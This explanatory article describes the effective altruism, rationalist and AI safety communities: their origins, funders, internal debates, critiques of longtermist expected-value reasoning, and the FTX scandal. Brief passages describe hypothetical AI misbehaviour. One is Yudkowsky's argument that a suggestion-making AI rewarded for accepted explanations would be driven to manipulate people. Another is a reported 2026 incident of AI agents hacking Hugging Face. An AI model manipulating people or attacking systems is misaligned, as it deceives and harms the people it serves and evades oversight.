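# Effective altruism and AI safety as a movement: internal factions, reputational damage and public hostility

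## Who the effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers are

Effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers are three overlapping communities that did much to bring the risk of an AI catastrophe to public attention. Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The rationalists are the community that grew around the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. They focus on clear reasoning and have worried about AI from the start. The AI safety movement includes the researchers, funders, advocates and policy staff who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Many of them came from the other two communities.

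### Origins

EA has its philosophical roots in an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972. Most people agree that a passer-by should save a drowning child even if it ruins his clothes. Singer held that distance makes no moral difference, so people who could save lives in poor countries by giving up some comforts should do that too. An AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes how people put this idea into practice. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good a charity does with each dollar. Earlier evaluators had mostly looked at overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income.

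In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded a small institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to build a superhumanly intelligent machine as soon as possible. Within a few years he had decided that such a machine could wipe out humanity, and the institute turned to preventing that. The worry is that a very capable system will pursue whatever objective its makers have given it, that they may specify the objective wrongly, and that they may notice too late to stop it. Yudkowsky also wrote hundreds of essays on probability, cognitive bias and how to change one's mind, first on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson and from 2009 on LessWrong, where readers could post their own.

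The two currents met in Oxford, where Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had set up to study threats to humanity's future. For a long time hardly anyone else studied the subject. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who became one of the field's main donors, recalls that when he took it up, nearly everyone who knew anything about it was in the Bay Area, "plus some in oxford at the FHI" (Tallinn 2025).

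| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky and others | Theory of safe AI; more recently, campaigning for a halt |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 (closed 2024) | Nick Bostrom | Academic research on existential risk |
| GiveWell | 2007 | Holden Karnofsky, Elie Hassenfeld | Charity evaluation and grants |
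| LessWrong | 2009 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Online forum |
| Giving What We Can | 2009 | William MacAskill, Toby Ord | Giving pledge |
| 80,000 Hours | 2011 | William MacAskill, Benjamin Todd | Career advice |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 2011 | William MacAskill, Toby Ord and others | Conferences, local groups, online forum |

The name "effective altruism" dates from late 2011, when people at Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours voted on a name for a joint charity. Several of these bodies already existed by then.

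AI safety grew from these beginnings into a field with its own employers. Technical researchers work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) or control (preventing damage from systems that might not). Others test models, write policy or campaign. They work at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at universities, government institutes and non-profits such as Redwood Research. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Redwood was one of the two main outside groups OpenAI turned to in July 2026, when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

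### Three causes and three terms

Effective altruists compare causes before they compare charities. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder associated with them, judges a problem by how many individuals it affects and how badly (importance), whether others are already addressing it (neglectedness), and how far additional money would help (tractability). A grave problem can still rank low if governments already spend heavily on it or nobody knows what to do about it.

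This way of thinking has led most of the movement to three causes: global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. The poverty work is the oldest and the easiest to measure. GiveWell compares the good each programme does per dollar with a fixed benchmark, and a programme must beat the benchmark by some multiple to qualify. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell lowered that multiple from eight to six in 2026, as expected donations rose. GiveWell thinks the change may allow about $90 million in grants that it would otherwise have refused. Much of the money pays for things such as malaria nets, preventive malaria medicine and vaccinations.

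The case for helping farmed animals is that suffering matters whoever suffers, and that factory farms hold a very large number of animals. A typical grant in Open Philanthropy's published list (the funder is now called Coefficient Giving) is $745,000 to a group called Catalyst for campaigns against cages. Global catastrophic risks are events that could kill vast numbers of people, and most of the money for this cause goes to reducing risks from AI and pandemics, including engineered ones. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who supports EA, told AFP that this third cause is "the most controversial one".

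Three terms recur throughout the disputes over these priorities.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even though people would survive.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. A longtermist might fund research that slightly lowers the chance of human extinction this century instead of buying malaria nets, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

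Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. For example, a graduate who could have worked for a charity might join a trading firm instead and pay the salaries of several charity workers. EA steered many early recruits into finance and consulting for this reason, as *The Economist* recalled in a leader that Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*.

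Longtermism and concern about AI don't require each other, though critics often treat them as a single position. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten or twenty years has enough reason to work on the problem for the sake of people alive today. A longtermist who thinks advanced AI is centuries away, or will be safe by default, could fund other causes.

### How far the communities overlap

EA and rationalism share many members, a habit of putting probabilities on beliefs and a conviction that preventing human extinction should be one of anyone's top priorities. Some people have had careers spanning all three communities. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, later led Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was once the roommate of her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

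The three communities differ most clearly in what they expect of their members. Effective altruists believe they have a moral duty to give or work where they can do the most good. Rationalists hold themselves to an intellectual standard, which does not require them to donate. AI safety is a field of work that people enter out of moral conviction, technical curiosity or concern for their own survival.

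Many effective altruists took a long time to accept AI as a cause. Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, joined it to research global health and, by Smith's account, was a bit sceptical of its interest in AI. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an EA conference in New York in October 2026, told AFP (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026) that he had at first found the turn to AI "a little bit off-putting", though he has since changed his mind.

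### The money

A few donors supply most of the funds. The largest are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, chose not to build up its own staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a centre for the study of philanthropy, that it set up a project with GiveWell that any like-minded donor could later use. The project became Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to mark its work for other donors. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had given more than $4 billion to that point; on its website it now reports over $8 billion since 2014. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Tuna says that over $200 million of that came from other donors, so she and Moskovitz supplied roughly four-fifths.

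The sums by cause come from the funders' own publications: Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), and GiveWell's post on its expansion.

| Funder and cause | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
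| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| Coefficient Giving, global health and farmed animals together | – | over $400 million | – |
| GiveWell, global health | – | $418 million | near or above $1 billion expected |

The rows cannot be added into a total, because GiveWell's grants include money from Coefficient Giving, which has raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, offered a common defence of the movement when he told AFP in November 2026 that global health "gets much more money than AI" and has done for many years. In these figures, global health spending was modestly ahead of AI spending in 2025, and the two are roughly level in 2026. AI spending is also growing faster. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, slightly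 more than in the whole of 2025.

Jaan Tallinn is the second large donor to AI safety. He made his money as a co-founder of Skype. Fortune (2020) reported that he began to worry about superhuman AI after investing early in the London company DeepMind. He then co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. By his own count, he funded $51 million of grants in 2024, having pledged $42 million. Much of his giving passes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates applications on behalf of donors and expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Tallinn gives a small fraction of what Coefficient Giving does, and an AI safety group that loses Coefficient's support has few other funders of similar size to turn to.

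Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly a third major donor and the best-known example of earning to give, until FTX collapsed in 2022. He later went to prison for fraud.

### Who effective altruists are

The best evidence on who these people are is the EA Survey. In the 2024 edition, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 70% of respondents leaned left, 68.8% were men, 75% were white and the average age was 32.4. Nolan and Forlini (2026) quote these figures correctly in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, but credit them to the Effective Altruism Forum, the website where the results appeared.

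Only 4.5% of respondents placed themselves on the right, against 11.9% in the centre and 7.3% who called themselves libertarian. Between 2022 and 2024 the group as a whole moved from the left towards the centre-left. Almost half were vegan or vegetarian. Of those who named a university, about 30% had attended one of the world's top 25. The median age rose from 25 in 2014 to 31, and more than half of respondents now have full-time jobs, so the popular image of a student movement is somewhat out of date. About 15% gave earning to give as their main career strategy, up from about 10% in 2022, even though Bankman-Fried had damaged the strategy's reputation.

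Rethink Priorities could not draw a random sample because nobody has a list of effective altruists. Instead, it posted an open invitation through the community's own channels, asked readers to share the link and accepted anyone who broadly identified with EA or had any involvement in it. One respondent would win $1,000 to give to charity. The survey team believes that people with weaker ties to EA were less likely to be among the 2,078 who took part. The results therefore describe committed members better than loosely involved ones. About 40% fewer people answered than in 2022, which could mean that the movement shrank after the FTX scandal or that the invitation reached fewer people. Rethink Priorities also has ties to the movement. It told the funding platform Manifund that its clients include Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Still, the leftward lean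 is far too large for any plausible error in sampling to reverse. The survey does not cover rationalists or AI safety researchers as such, so its percentages do not describe those groups.

### What "the movement" means

EA has no leader, official spokesperson or membership roll. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and supports local groups, but it cannot expel anyone or tell a funder what to fund. Giving What We Can has a list of people who have taken its pledge, but people can take the pledge without calling themselves effective altruists. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit, described EA to AFP as "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". That description is fair, but it is also convenient, because it lets people share EA's ideas, funding and friendships without accepting the name when it is unpopular.

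Funding is no more reliable a guide to who belongs to the movement. When Jacco (2025), a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to add up EA funding over the years, a reader objected that being "an EA funder" is not a yes-or-no matter, because all sorts of foundations give to the same charities. Jacco's first figures showed a decline since 2022, but a fuller list of funders contradicted it.

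The label fits AI safety researchers least well. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent people in the field, came to it after decades of academic work on neural networks, and neither their training nor their standing came from EA. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, has credited 80,000 Hours with pointing him towards the subject but has denied being an advocate of EA. Dario Amodei says that he is not part of it. Claims about what "the movement" wants or did can therefore be checked only if they name a particular funder, organisation or group of people.

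## 2007–2021: the first disputes over causes, evidence and who decides

Karnofsky and Hassenfeld first heard about the danger from AI in 2007, the year they started GiveWell. Acquaintances told them about Yudkowsky's work and about Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good. Karnofsky found the ideas fascinating but did not fund them. He wrote on GiveWell's blog in 2010 that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was not a strong opportunity for a donor. In 2017 he oversaw a $30 million grant to an AI company.

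### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

GiveWell's readers kept asking whether they should give to the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky answered them in 2012 with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it.

The institute expected that someone would eventually build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It thought the AGI would try to maximise a "utility function", a rule that scores possible outcomes. The institute hoped to work out the theory of a "Friendly" utility function, one that fitted what humans want, before anyone built the machine.

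Karnofsky had three main objections. One was that a machine built on such a theory would still be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the errors.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides what to do. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action itself. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software could run as a tool, and that an AGI that ran as one could help people design a safe agent later.

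His last objection was that the institute's scenario required too many things to happen in the right order. He argued that lesser AI systems might change the world so much that early theory became useless, and he compared some of the institute's work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself. He thought it had few impressive endorsements and set itself few tests. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it, though he still considered existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

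Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky addressed only the question of tools. He argued that a program that "just makes suggestions", however harmless that sounds in English, still needs someone to write the mathematics that picks them. If the program recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cancer-curing protein, humans cannot check the claim themselves and must take it on faith. If its makers reward it for explanations that people accept, they give it a reason to manipulate people. Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place their own orders, because asking a human is often too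 slow or adds too little.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. Karnofsky later wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, might make agents much easier to build than tools. The objection about untested theory held up better. The institute agreed that a Friendly design would be very hard to get right, and took this as a reason to start early.

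### Why he changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from being a sceptic of funding AI safety to an advocate. He gave the full history in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 he had assumed that any important topic has experts. Few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments, so he inferred that the others had good counterarguments but weren't bothering to state them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reason for dismissing the risk.

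Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to what MIRI had been arguing without much success. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it attracted a lot of praise. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that matching a machine's values to human ones was a real problem. None of the criticisms Karnofsky saw convinced him, and he saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held in Puerto Rico in early 2015 finally convinced him that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

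Most of this evidence showed that the sceptical experts Karnofsky had deferred to had not thought much about the question. That is a good reason to stop deferring to them, but it is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Karnofsky also acknowledged that he had come to trust effective altruists more, partly because they had noticed AI early, and that this trust made him readier to believe their arguments about AI. He said he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind.

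The change also loosened the standard of evidence on which GiveWell had built its reputation. Karnofsky had once been pessimistic about any project that could not try something, see the result and adjust. By 2016 he thought that careful reasoning could sometimes be enough without such feedback, though he still believed that much of the movement gave feedback too little weight. That year he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make AI a major priority. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records that in October 2017 the funder recommended $3.75 million over three years for the institute he had criticised.

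### The OpenAI grant

A much larger grant had come in March 2017. The terms in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) were $10 million a year for three years and a seat for Karnofsky on the board of OpenAI, a non-profit founded in 2015. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week.

After OpenAI asked about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if someone built transformative AI within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. From inside OpenAI, a funder could press for safety research, learn how the field worked and make the subject more respectable. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers,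 Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The grant drew criticism within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI already had plenty of money, so the money could not be the point. He thought OpenAI was getting approval from people known for worrying about AI. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A contributor to a later Effective Altruism Forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, recalled a more casual arrangement, writing that young organisations commonly give seats to large backers and that Sam Altman's attitude had been closer to extending an invitation than to selling a seat.

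Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did. The forum contributor thought it was hard to tell what any one director changes, and added that legal limits might prevent people from sharing what they knew. Outsiders therefore have little evidence by which to judge the grant. The Amodeis left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic in 2021.

### The expected-value argument

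Many effective altruists had a more general reason for moving money from malaria nets to existential risk. *The case for reducing existential risks*, from 80,000 Hours, argues without numbers that as long as civilisation survives, it has the chance to solve its other problems. Bostrom quantified the idea in 2013.

He assumed that humanity never leaves Earth and keeps a steady population of one billion for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 100 million lives in expectation. If the calculation is right, almost any contribution to human survival does more good than almost any other charity.

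Nobody can measure a change of 10⁻⁸ in the risk of extinction, so a donor who relies on expected-value calculations can justify nearly anything by making up a small probability. In 2012, supporters of the Singularity Institute told Karnofsky that it deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny. He called this reasoning a form of "Pascal's Mugging". In that thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to oblige you to pay. The term came from the institute, whose leaders also rejected the argument.

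Longtermists usually reply that the risk is not tiny. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. These figures are guesses too, and in a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, over 30% of Americans put the chance of extinction within 50 years below one in ten million. Even with a correct estimate of the risk, a donor would not know how far a given grant reduces it. Longtermists have stronger evidence where people have measured the hazard. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill calculate that early searches for dangerous asteroids cost about 14 cents per expected life saved.

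**The size of the future.** In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad grants nearly every longtermist moral premise but disputes the estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives. He wrote the paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre of longtermist research, and the journal *Ethics* published a version as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

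Humanity could die out in any century, so for all 10¹⁶ lives to be lived, it must survive ten million centuries in a row. If the risk per century is r, the chance of this is (1 − r) to the power of ten million. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r must fall to about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6, but the difference doesn't affect his point). That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than Ord's estimate for the present century. Bostrom's tiny reduction in total risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, across ages that nobody alive can influence.

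If donors can instead reduce the risk only in this century, and every later century carries a risk r, then humanity can expect about 1/r centuries, including this one, once it survives this one. At Bostrom's figure of a billion lives per century, cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would save about 10/r lives in expectation.

| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected lives gained by cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
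|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 |
| one in a million | about 10 million |
| none for a billion years | 100 million |

Bostrom's figure appears only in the last row. Expecting a more dangerous future lowers the estimated value of surviving the present.

Thorstad applies similar reasoning to a published estimate of the value of preventing engineered pandemics. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had imagined spending $250 billion to reduce that risk by 1%. On their most favourable assumptions, this saved a year of life for 12.5 cents. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rises to $50. When he also counts only the reduction in this century's risk, it rises to $250. His benchmark for GiveWell's best charities is about $100 per year of life. Under more optimistic assumptions about the total risk, preventing pandemics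 is still more cost-effective than those charities in some versions of the model.

Longtermists can answer that the risk will not stay high. People might settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone, or a well-designed AI might help prevent other catastrophes. The present would then be an unusually dangerous period before a long safe one, and the lower rows of the table would apply. In a companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis. He thinks it is the best way to rescue the argument, but finds little support for it. For Bostrom's sum to be even approximately right, the risk would have to fall to around one in a million per century or less and stay there.

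Other philosophers have made arguments that would rule out this calculation. Jan Narveson held that morality is about making people happy and that we are neutral about creating happy people, so the 10¹⁶ possible lives would add nothing. Chiara Cordelli has argued that rich donors owe reparation to people whom unjust institutions have harmed, so some of the money is not theirs to spend on whatever does the most good.

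Longtermists reply that neutrality about creating people is hard to hold consistently, since nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad to create a child whose life would be pure agony. Greaves and MacAskill add that when the stakes are large enough, the duty to do what is best outweighs most competing duties. Thorstad, a critic of the argument, grants that many of the moral objections would be hard to sustain if saving a future life really cost 14 cents.

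Extinction would also kill everyone alive today. With eight billion people on Earth, cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸ would save 80 lives in expectation. Malaria nets would save as many for $400,000, at the GiveWell estimate of $5,000 a life that Thorstad uses. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. So donors who care only about living people can still put AI first if they believe that the danger is near and that their money reduces it noticeably.

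### Politics and institutions

Other critics objected mainly to what the calculations left out. In 2015 the philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* in the *London Review of Books*, under the title "Stop the Robot Apocalypse". She complained that he told readers how to relieve misery without asking what produces it, such as the rules of trade and finance, war or the exploitation of workers. She also thought the method itself discouraged such questions. To compare a career in revolutionary politics with one in banking, an effective altruist would have to estimate the probability and value of an unrecognisably different society. Since nobody can do that, she argued, people end up choosing among the options that existing institutions offer.

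The political scientist Emily Clough made a more specific version of the case in *Boston Review* the same year. If a charity opens a good clinic in a poor district and the most determined patients leave the state clinic for it, the state clinic loses the people most likely to demand improvements, and those who remain may be worse off. A trial that follows only the charity's patients will not detect this harm. In 2021 Alice Crary argued in *Radical Philosophy* that effective altruists could not repair such faults by adding politics to their list of causes, because their idea of neutral measurement was itself mistaken.

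Brian Berkey answered this "institutional critique" in the journal *Utilitas* in 2018. He argued that effective altruism already requires its followers to support political reform if it would do more good than direct aid, so critics who believe it would are disagreeing with the movement about facts. Critics who want people to pursue reform even when it does less good, he argued, have to explain why the poor should go without help that would have benefited them more. Berkey found no version of the critique that was both plausible and incompatible with the movement's principles.

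He is persuasive about the principles, but Srinivasan and Clough were mainly describing a practice, and a movement with the right principles can still use methods that keep steering it towards whatever is easiest to measure. That practice was changing, though. Open Philanthropy was already working with and through institutions, paying for campaigns on criminal justice and farm animals in the United States and taking a seat on OpenAI's board. By the end of the decade it was harder to accuse the movement of ignoring power, and more natural to ask who had given it power of its own.

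### "Democratising Risk"

Two researchers inside the field took up that question in December 2021 in *Democratising Risk*, a paper later revised as a book chapter. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded. They thought the study of existential risk should meet high standards because it had received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists and could affect the lives of many people.

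Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of longtermism, transhumanism (the hope of using technology to transform human nature) and a form of utilitarianism that adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. They argued that few people hold these views, yet the views had shaped how the field defined its subject. If an existential catastrophe is the loss of humanity's "potential", someone has to decide what that potential is, and a world that stayed as it is might count as a catastrophe.

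They also feared that someone who believes 10¹⁶ lives are at stake could justify extreme measures, and they pointed to Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as a defence against dangerous technology. They wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from longtermist ethics, borrow from established work on risk and disasters, and let the public help decide which risks to accept. Critics on the left later made a related argument about the movement's ideological origins under the label TESCREAL.

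Cremer described the paper's reception in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She wrote that some readers had helped generously, while others had urged her and Kemp not to publish, and that the two had lost friends and collaborators over the paper. She also wrote that senior scholars had told them privately that criticising central figures could cost them and their institutes funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She did not name the scholars, and she acknowledged that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified. She proposed remedies, including breaking up the large funding bodies, relying less on a few technology billionaires and giving ordinary members more control.

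Some defenders answered that the paper's early readers had objected to its quality, as reviewers are supposed to do. Others denied that the field depended on the philosophy the paper described, since many people who are neither utilitarians nor transhumanists want humanity to survive. Some also doubted the paper's remedy, because future generations cannot vote and a public that thinks extinction almost impossible may choose to do nothing about it.

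Cremer's account shows why a researcher might keep quiet without being asked to, though it does not establish that any funder punished anyone. When one donor supports much of a field, fear of losing its money can silence people even if that fear is unfounded. In 2022 effective altruists ran a contest that offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement, but it gave the winners no say in how the movement spent the rest of its money.

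## 2022–2023: the FTX collapse and the scandals that followed

By 2022 a large and fast-growing part of that money came from Sam Bankman-Fried. MacAskill met him in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and persuaded him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried went to work at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and in the autumn of 2017 he started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

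Much of what outsiders know about Alameda's early days comes from TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023. The founders planned to donate half the profits, and the main backers and nearly all the first employees were effective altruists. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Tallinn lent the firm $110 million in the cryptocurrency ether. TIME's sources thought that without them Alameda would have needed months to raise a similar amount, and on worse terms. In spring 2019, while still running Alameda, Bankman-Fried opened FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to buy and sell cryptocurrencies.

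### The Future Fund and the publicity of 2022

In February 2022 FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Future Fund* lists MacAskill among the fund's team members.

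By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It gave more than a hundred "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to hand out, and typically approved their choices within 72 hours. A public call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 69. But most of the money, $73 million, went to 25 projects that the fund's own staff chose. Effective altruism itself was the largest category at $34 million, ahead of pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million) and AI ($20 million).

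TIME put the fund's total by November at more than $160 million. About $33 million of it went to organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, $13.9 million to CEA and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute. Fortune (2022) noted that Beckstead also advised Longview. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but they meant that several of the people best placed to question the donor worked with organisations that depended on him.

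MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for longtermism, came out in August 2022. TIME put him on its cover, *The New Yorker* ran a long profile, and Elon Musk recommended the book as "a close match for my philosophy". Bankman-Fried hosted a dinner for the book at a Manhattan restaurant where the tasting menu cost $438 a head. In FTX advertisements, he said he was in crypto to make "the biggest global impact for good", and he spent heavily on the failed congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist. When Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to him as a possible partner. MacAskill replied "Very much so!" when Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

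### The collapse and the conviction

On 2 November 2022 the trade publication CoinDesk published a balance sheet from Alameda. A large share of the firm's assets was FTT, a token created by FTX, so Alameda's solvency depended on confidence in FTX. Binance, a rival exchange, announced it would sell its FTT, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX. FTX could not pay them because Alameda had already spent much of the money. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

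The Future Fund's team resigned that week and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Researchers who had hired staff or left jobs relying on a grant lost their income. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, drawing on Reuters' reporting, described others who had received the money but feared that a court would make them return it, or were unsure whether it was right to keep it.

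Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022 and sent him to the United States (Fortune, 2024). In November 2023 a jury in New York convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years* explains how the fraud worked. Bankman-Fried told customers that FTX kept their deposits separate and safe, but he had colleagues change FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited sums. The money paid for investments, property and political donations, and repaid Alameda's debts. Alameda's lenders and FTX's investors received false financial information. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

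Bankman-Fried still disputes his conviction, arguing that FTX was short of cash but always had enough assets, and that customers have since been repaid with interest. The bankruptcy estate did repay most of them, but it valued their holdings at November 2022's depressed prices, so many missed the later rise in the market. Kaplan refused to give him credit for any recovery. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 and called the evidence "robust", according to Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). The court relied on a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that a person can commit wire fraud without intending the victim to end up poorer. Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme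 Court to take up his case, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026).

### What the leaders had heard

After the collapse, MacAskill wrote of his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried and his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". Within weeks, Semafor published *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*, and TIME followed with a much more detailed investigation.

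In April 2018 four Alameda executives, including Mac Aulay, confronted Bankman-Fried at a meeting in Berkeley. In a document prepared for the meeting and seen by TIME, they accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive. He refused, and the management team left with about half of the 30 employees.

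Around that time and in the following months, according to four people who knew of the conversations, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had taken full ownership of Alameda after agreeing to hold 40%, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. By the end of 2018 CEA's leaders were debating whether he should stay on its board. In emails that TIME reviewed, one leader complained that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019, and CEA has not explained why.

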